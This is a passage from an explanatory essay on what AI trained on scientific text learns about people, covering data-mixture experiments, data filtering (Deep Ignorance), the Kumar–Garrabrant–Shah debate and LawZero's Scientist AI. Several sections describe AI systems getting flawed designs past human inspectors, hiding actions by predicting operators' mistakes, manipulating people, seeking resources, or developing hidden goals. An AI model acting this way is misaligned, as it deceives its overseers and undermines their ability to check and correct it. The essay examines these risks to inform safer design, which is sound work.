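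Training a full-sized model on every mixture would have taken too much compute. Instead, the researchers trained 512 tiny models on random mixtures, fitted a statistical model that predicts test results from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted results. They then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens of each chosen mixture.

The mixture chosen for both tests had about six times as many science pages as the original web text, more pages on home and hobbies, and fewer on entertainment and literature. With this mixture, scores on ARC-Challenge rose from 34.0% to 40.6%. Scores on Social IQa, whose questions cover why people in everyday situations act as they do or how they will feel afterwards, fell from 49.9% to 47.8%.

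This looks like a trade of social understanding for science, but the drop is too small to support that. By the standard that Wettig and colleagues followed, according to Gu and colleagues, Social IQa has 1,000 questions with three options each. The standard error of the difference between two scores is about

√(0.499 × 0.501 / 1000 + 0.478 × 0.522 / 1000) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 points, slightly more than the drop itself. The two models answered the same questions, which could make the real uncertainty smaller, but each score comes from a single trained model, and training another on the same mixture might change it again. For ARC-Challenge, with 1,172 questions, the standard error is 2.0 points, so a rise of 6.6 is unlikely to be chance.

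The other mixtures give more reason to doubt that there is a trade-off. FineWeb-Edu, in the last row, is a filter that keeps pages another model classifies as educational.

| Training text | Science & Technology pages | Social Life pages | ARC-Challenge | Social IQa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original web text | 4.1% | 4.8% | 34.0% | 49.9% |
| Topics chosen for both tests | 25.5% | 5.1% | 40.6% | 47.8% |
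| Topics chosen for MMLU only | 26.3% | 0.1% | 38.7% | 48.8% |
| Topics chosen for HellaSwag only | 2.3% | 6.1% | 32.8% | 47.6% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 15.8% | 1.3% | 42.3% | 47.9% |

The mixture for both tests had slightly more pages about social life than the original text. The researchers removed nearly all such pages from the mixture for MMLU, and the model trained on it scored a point higher on Social IQa than the model trained on the mixture for both tests. The model trained on the most pages about social life scored lowest.

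The share of academic writing does not explain the drop either. Two of the format mixtures raised that share from 2.7% to about 17%, but one of the resulting models scored 50.6% on Social IQa, slightly above the original, and the other scored 47.4%.

These results suggest that a modest change in subject matter has little effect on this kind of social reasoning, at least in small models. They do not show what would happen if developers removed all text about people from the training data. The mixture for MMLU had hardly any pages labelled "Social Life", but it still contained plenty about politics, crime and religion, which all involve writing about people. The models were also so small that their scores were not very far above the 33% expected from guessing, so a larger model might reveal a difference.

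### Models with purer training text

Some models were trained only on papers, but they are less capable than Galactica. The best known is SciBERT, which Peng and colleagues used to measure the tone of grant proposals. Its developers trained it on 1.14 million papers, mostly in biomedicine and the rest in computer science, according to *Investigating the originality of scientific papers across time and domain* (2025). That came to 3.17 billion tokens, less than Galactica got from Wikipedia alone. *Galactica* also mentions ScholarBERT, a model with 770 million parameters and a corpus of over 200 billion tokens.

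The training text of such models is much better suited to the question, but the models are hard to test. SciBERT learned to fill in missing words and cannot hold a conversation or answer exam questions without further training. Peng and colleagues had to train it on labelled sentences before it could rate tone, so some of its ability to recognise positive language came from the labels. Training SciBERT and ordinary BERT identically on a task about authors' motives, then comparing their results, would fairly test whether learning from papers had helped. I know of no such comparison, nor of any large model from 2025 or 2026 that was trained only on scientific text and tested on social reasoning.

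Another approach is to start from a finished model and trace its abilities back to particular documents. An influence function estimates how much a model's error on a test question would fall if one training document counted for slightly more:

influence ≈ g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_doc

The vector g_doc describes how the loss on the document changes as each parameter changes, and g_test does the same for the test question. The matrix H describes how the training loss curves around the finished model. If the two vectors point in similar directions after adjusting for that curvature, learning from the document also helped with the question.

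H is too large to calculate exactly for a big model, so researchers approximate it. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) approximated it using only some of the model's parameters, and traced mathematical and programming skills to examples used in later training. Difficult mathematics problems, for example, also helped with code. The study leaves common sense for future work and does not cover social reasoning.

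*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) proposes testing more directly which kinds of pretraining text improve theory of mind. It also cites earlier research in which models trained to follow instructions outperformed children on theory of mind tests, while models with only pretraining did not. Galactica had some practice with prompts but no separate instruction training, so its scores may understate what it had learned about people. A science-only model given ordinary instruction training might understand people better than Galactica's results suggest.

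## Two proposals: leave the human content out, or record who said what

Developers who worry about what a scientific AI system learns about people can keep such knowledge out of its training data, or they can keep the data and change what the system learns to do with it. AI safety researchers have argued about the first approach since at least 2019. The second is part of a design called Scientist AI.

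### The argument over human models

In 2019 two AI safety researchers, Kumar and Garrabrant, urged their colleagues to work more on powerful AI that doesn't model humans. Their first reason was that people can check such a system's work more reliably. Suppose a system designs a transit network for a new city, and people inspect the design before building it. If the system knows nothing about people, a design that looks good to the inspectors probably is good. If it has learned what people approve of, it may have found a bad design that looks good, which can be easier than finding a good one.

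Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that half of the designs are good, and that the inspectors approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The probability that an approved design is good is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

If the system has learned what inspectors overlook and gets 60% of its bad designs past them, the probability that an approved design is good falls to 0.60, even though the inspectors are as careful as before. Spin weakens a doctor's judgement of a drug in much the same way.

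The second reason is that a faulty system with a good psychological model of its operators could predict their mistakes and hide what it was doing, which would be much harder for a system that knew only about puzzles. Kumar and Garrabrant consider modelling people "very close" to manipulating them, meaning that a small change to the design could turn one into the other.

They expected a system trained in a computer-generated virtual world to learn less about people than one trained on human text or video. Papers are human text, so this was not a recommendation to train models on them. They also conceded that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who set them.

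Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, objected that avoiding human models would mean giving up human oversight of a system's reasoning, and that this oversight might do more for safety. A system that solves physics problems can learn from whether its answers are right, which reveals little about people. If people also judge its reasoning, it learns about them from their judgements. Shah guessed, for illustration, that this might increase the human information in a physics system tenfold, but add only 1% in a system for sales or marketing, which has to learn about people anyway. Shah also doubted that keeping a far more capable system ignorant of people would protect them. If such a system sought more resources, it would have a reason to study people and could do so quickly.

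By the time Garrabrant and Shah debated the question in 2021, Garrabrant had come to prefer a different argument. He thought it should be easier to notice that an AI system built for physics is thinking about people at all than to tell whether a system that has to think about people is manipulating them. Both expected that AI without human models was unlikely to succeed. Shah thought oversight had a much better chance, while Garrabrant was pessimistic enough about oversight to want both options explored.

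Garrabrant's argument is little help with a model trained on papers. Such a model lowers its training loss by using clues about authors, so an overseer who found that it represents people's aims could not treat that as a sign of trouble.

### Filtering by field

A less drastic version of the first approach removes only the research that would be most useful to a manipulator. *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, Skladany's essay in *Noema*, calls on lawmakers to ban behavioural economics and neuroscience research from training data. The ban would cover work on framing effects, in which how a choice is presented changes what people choose, and on other biases such as loss aversion. It wouldn't explicitly cover psychology as a whole, though much of behavioural economics is hard to separate from it. Companies would have to document their compliance and disclose random samples of their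 data, and governments could pay hackers who got a model to reveal banned content.

Skladany admits that a model might learn the same weaknesses from the way people communicate, but does not think this justifies supplying the research. The hackers' bounties would have the same problem, since a model that can explain loss aversion may have learned about it from a newspaper. Galactica, for instance, had learned a good deal of psychology even though Meta had dropped the field from one of the model's main training sources.

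There is good evidence that removing a topic from the training data can work, at least for some kinds of knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models ignorant of biology related to weapons, using harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then dropped every training document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage, which roughly halved the number removed there. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text.

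The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They did no better than chance on biology questions scored by the probability they gave to each full answer. The researchers then trained them further on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models showed substantial resistance to relearning the material over 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred.

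Casper, a lead author, says in the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* that the model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper is more cautious, noting that 10,000 training steps is not much for a determined attacker and that the filtered models could use the missing knowledge when it appeared in the prompt. Similarly, if a model had never read about framing effects, someone could put a chapter on them in its prompt and ask it to apply the advice.

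Filtering probably would not work as well for rhetoric. O'Brien and colleagues compare their results with other researchers' attempts to filter out toxic text, which did not reliably make models harder to misuse. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can show without any precise knowledge. The measured size of a framing effect is a precise fact, but calling disappointing results "encouraging" is a tendency that a model can pick up from papers in almost any field.

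The counts of hype give an idea of how much text a filter would have to remove. In 2020 the average abstract in orthopaedic surgery contained 2.6 words from Millar's list. If these words were scattered at random, the share of abstracts with at least two of them would be

1 − e^(−2.6) × (1 + 2.6) ≈ 0.73

The rule that removed 8.4% of documents when filtering for biology would therefore remove about 73% of these abstracts when filtering for hype. The true share may be lower, because promotional words probably cluster in certain abstracts. But full papers are much longer, so the rule would leave few of them.

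Deleting text also can't undo spin by omission, such as leaving the deaths out of the fulvestrant abstract. A ban on behavioural economics would probably miss Boutron's experiment on how spin affects clinicians, because it is medical research.

### Facts and claims in Scientist AI

LawZero, a research organization that develops ideas of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the second approach in *The Case for Scientist AI*. The core of its design is the Predictor, which receives a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that it is true. An ordinary language model instead gives the probability of the next word. After "fulvestrant was as effective as", the word "anastrozole" can be very probable whether or not the drugs are equally effective.

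Before training, a process called contextualization sorts the data into factual statements and communication acts. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and mathematical proofs count as factual. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a certain person or organization said something at a certain time and place. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the design, gives the example of the Flat Earth Society, which stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². It is true that the society said this, even though the claim itself is almost certainly false.

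The boundary between the two kinds is less clear than the definitions suggest. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, but scientists infer this from many studies and don't measure it directly. Someone therefore has to decide which conclusions are settled, and by 2007 many muscle researchers might have counted the claim about beta amyloid as one of them.

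The Predictor learns to approximate

P(y | x, D)

which is the probability that statement y is true, given the context x of the question and the whole labelled dataset D. For every recorded claim, training has to include a hidden variable for whether the claim is true. The Predictor never observes this variable and has to estimate it from everything else in the data. A second component, the Explainer, proposes possible explanations z, and the Predictor can average over them:

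P(y) = Σ P(z) × P(y | z)

For example, if the Explainer proposes two hypotheses, that a drug works and that it doesn't, the Predictor estimates how likely each is and how well each would explain what the authors wrote.

The design remains almost entirely untested. Bengio and colleagues set out what contextualization must achieve, but they provide no finished algorithm and report no experiments. LawZero's list of published research includes no test of contextualization either. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether current frontier models' probabilities are consistent with the averaging formula. This provides a useful baseline, but those models have not had the training that LawZero proposes.

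As a cheap first experiment, the researchers suggest training an ordinary language model further on labelled data with the new objective. The 30 pairs of cancer abstracts that Yun and colleagues used would make a good test. If labelling helps a model separate claims from facts, spin should raise its ratings of the treatments much less than it raised the ratings given by the models Yun's team tested.

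### One conclusion, three treatments

The published conclusion that fulvestrant was as effective as anastrozole shows how the proposals differ in practice.

| What developers do with the conclusion | What the model receives | What it could learn about the drugs | What it could learn about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it as it is | The authors' sentence, as part of the abstract | That the drugs are equally good, or that people write this about them | How authors word a result like this, and which earlier phrases suggest that they will |
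| Filter by field: medicine | Nothing | Nothing from this trial | Nothing from these authors, but similar habits from other fields |
| Record it as a claim | "Osborne and colleagues stated in 2002 that fulvestrant was as effective as anastrozole" | How probable the claim is, given the figures and other trials | Who made the claim, how well it fits the evidence, and how far to trust these authors in future |

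The filter would have to cover medicine, because the sentence comes from cancer research and a filter that removed only behavioural economics and neuroscience would miss it. But a filter on medicine would remove the hazard ratio along with the spin, which is a serious loss for a system meant to help with science.

A lot depends on how the software writes the record in the last row. Keeping the authors' exact words leaves all their hedges and boosters in the data, while a paraphrase may distort the claim, as language models' summaries of papers often do. Bengio and colleagues intend contextualization to add information without removing any, which favours exact words. They also describe how to recover ordinary next-word predictions from the Predictor, so someone could still ask it how these authors would probably continue a sentence and get spin in reply. But a question about the drug itself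 would no longer call for an imitation of the authors.

"As effective as" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the trial found no significant difference, which is true, or that the drugs work equally well, which the trial did not establish. The design requires the Predictor to treat such ambiguity as uncertainty. But some spin contains no false or ambiguous statement. For example, the abstract's figure for how long responses to fulvestrant lasted is accurate and misleads only because the abstract emphasizes it, so checking each claim separately would not reveal the spin.

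### Judging claims and modelling motives

Labelling takes away a reason to imitate authors, but it may give the Predictor a new reason to understand them. Let T mean that a drug works and C that its investigators claim it does. The claim changes the odds in favour of T by a factor of

P(C | T) / P(C | not T)

If investigators make the claim in 90% of cases when the drug works and 10% when it doesn't, the claim multiplies the odds that the drug works by a factor of 9, so even odds become a probability of 90%. If they make it 90% of the time either way, the factor is 1 and the claim is no evidence that the drug works. An AI system needs to know something about the investigators to choose the right factor.

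That knowledge need not include their motives. A record of how often an author's earlier claims held up might be enough, just as people rely on weather forecasters without considering their motives. Obvious clues to motive can also be weak. For example, industry funding is a poor guide to whether a paper contains spin. And when the Predictor has the trial's figures, the authors' opinion of them adds very little. It could assess fulvestrant from the hazard ratio and its confidence interval, without information about what Osborne's team hoped to find.

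Authors' motives matter more when data are missing. A reader who suspects that authors report only their most flattering results will guess that the unreported ones were worse. That guess would have been right for the fulvestrant abstract.

They also matter when many authors repeat one another. If 200 papers repeating the beta amyloid claim were independent evidence, and each multiplied its odds by only 1.1, together they would multiply them by

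1.1²⁰⁰ ≈ 190 million

In fact the supporting data all came from one laboratory. To avoid this mistake, the Predictor has to infer who copied whom, and it would help to model why authors who need a grant repeat an accepted hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts about the world will usually explain the data best, because a single fact can account for many statements. They acknowledge that this assumption needs testing. In the myositis literature, a shared habit of citing the same reviews can also account for many statements.

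The researchers acknowledge that the Predictor would know about people. They expect it to model planning and deception, and they say it could assign probabilities to intentions even though it could never observe them. By Kumar and Garrabrant's standard, it would have the kind of knowledge that makes manipulation easy.

LawZero replies that the Predictor would have no reason to use it. Unlike training on human ratings, the Predictor's training must never depend on what happens after it answers, a requirement LawZero calls consequence-invariance. The Predictor also answers in probabilities, which leave less room for persuasion than an essay does, and people can check them against later trials without judging how convincing they sound.

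Goals could still arise by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove, under assumptions, that the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most

C × R

Here R is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply such a share. Nobody can calculate either number in practice. The researchers argue that both are small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. For example, if 10,000 independent mistakes each have a 1% chance of occurring, the probability that they all occur is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

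The theorem does not require the mistakes to be independent, which matters because a single bias can cause thousands of them. All 22 models that Yun and colleagues tested erred in the same direction on spun abstracts, probably because they all tended to rely on the conclusions. If a Predictor similarly relied too much on reassuring claims about safety, its mistakes would be coordinated even without a hidden goal.

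Other people or programs could also use what the Predictor has learned. Someone could write 100 versions of an abstract, ask the Predictor how likely each is to convince a busy doctor, and publish the most convincing one. The Predictor would only have answered questions, but its model of people would have been used to persuade a reader. LawZero's design includes a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. Designers are more likely to specify deadly toxins than a slightly flattering abstract, and the paper's guarantees don't cover deliberate misuse.

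Developers could try to combine the two approaches by recording that somebody made a claim but leaving out the name. The Predictor would then learn less about particular scientists and their allies, but it would also lose the easiest way to detect that several supporting papers, like those on beta amyloid, share a single source.
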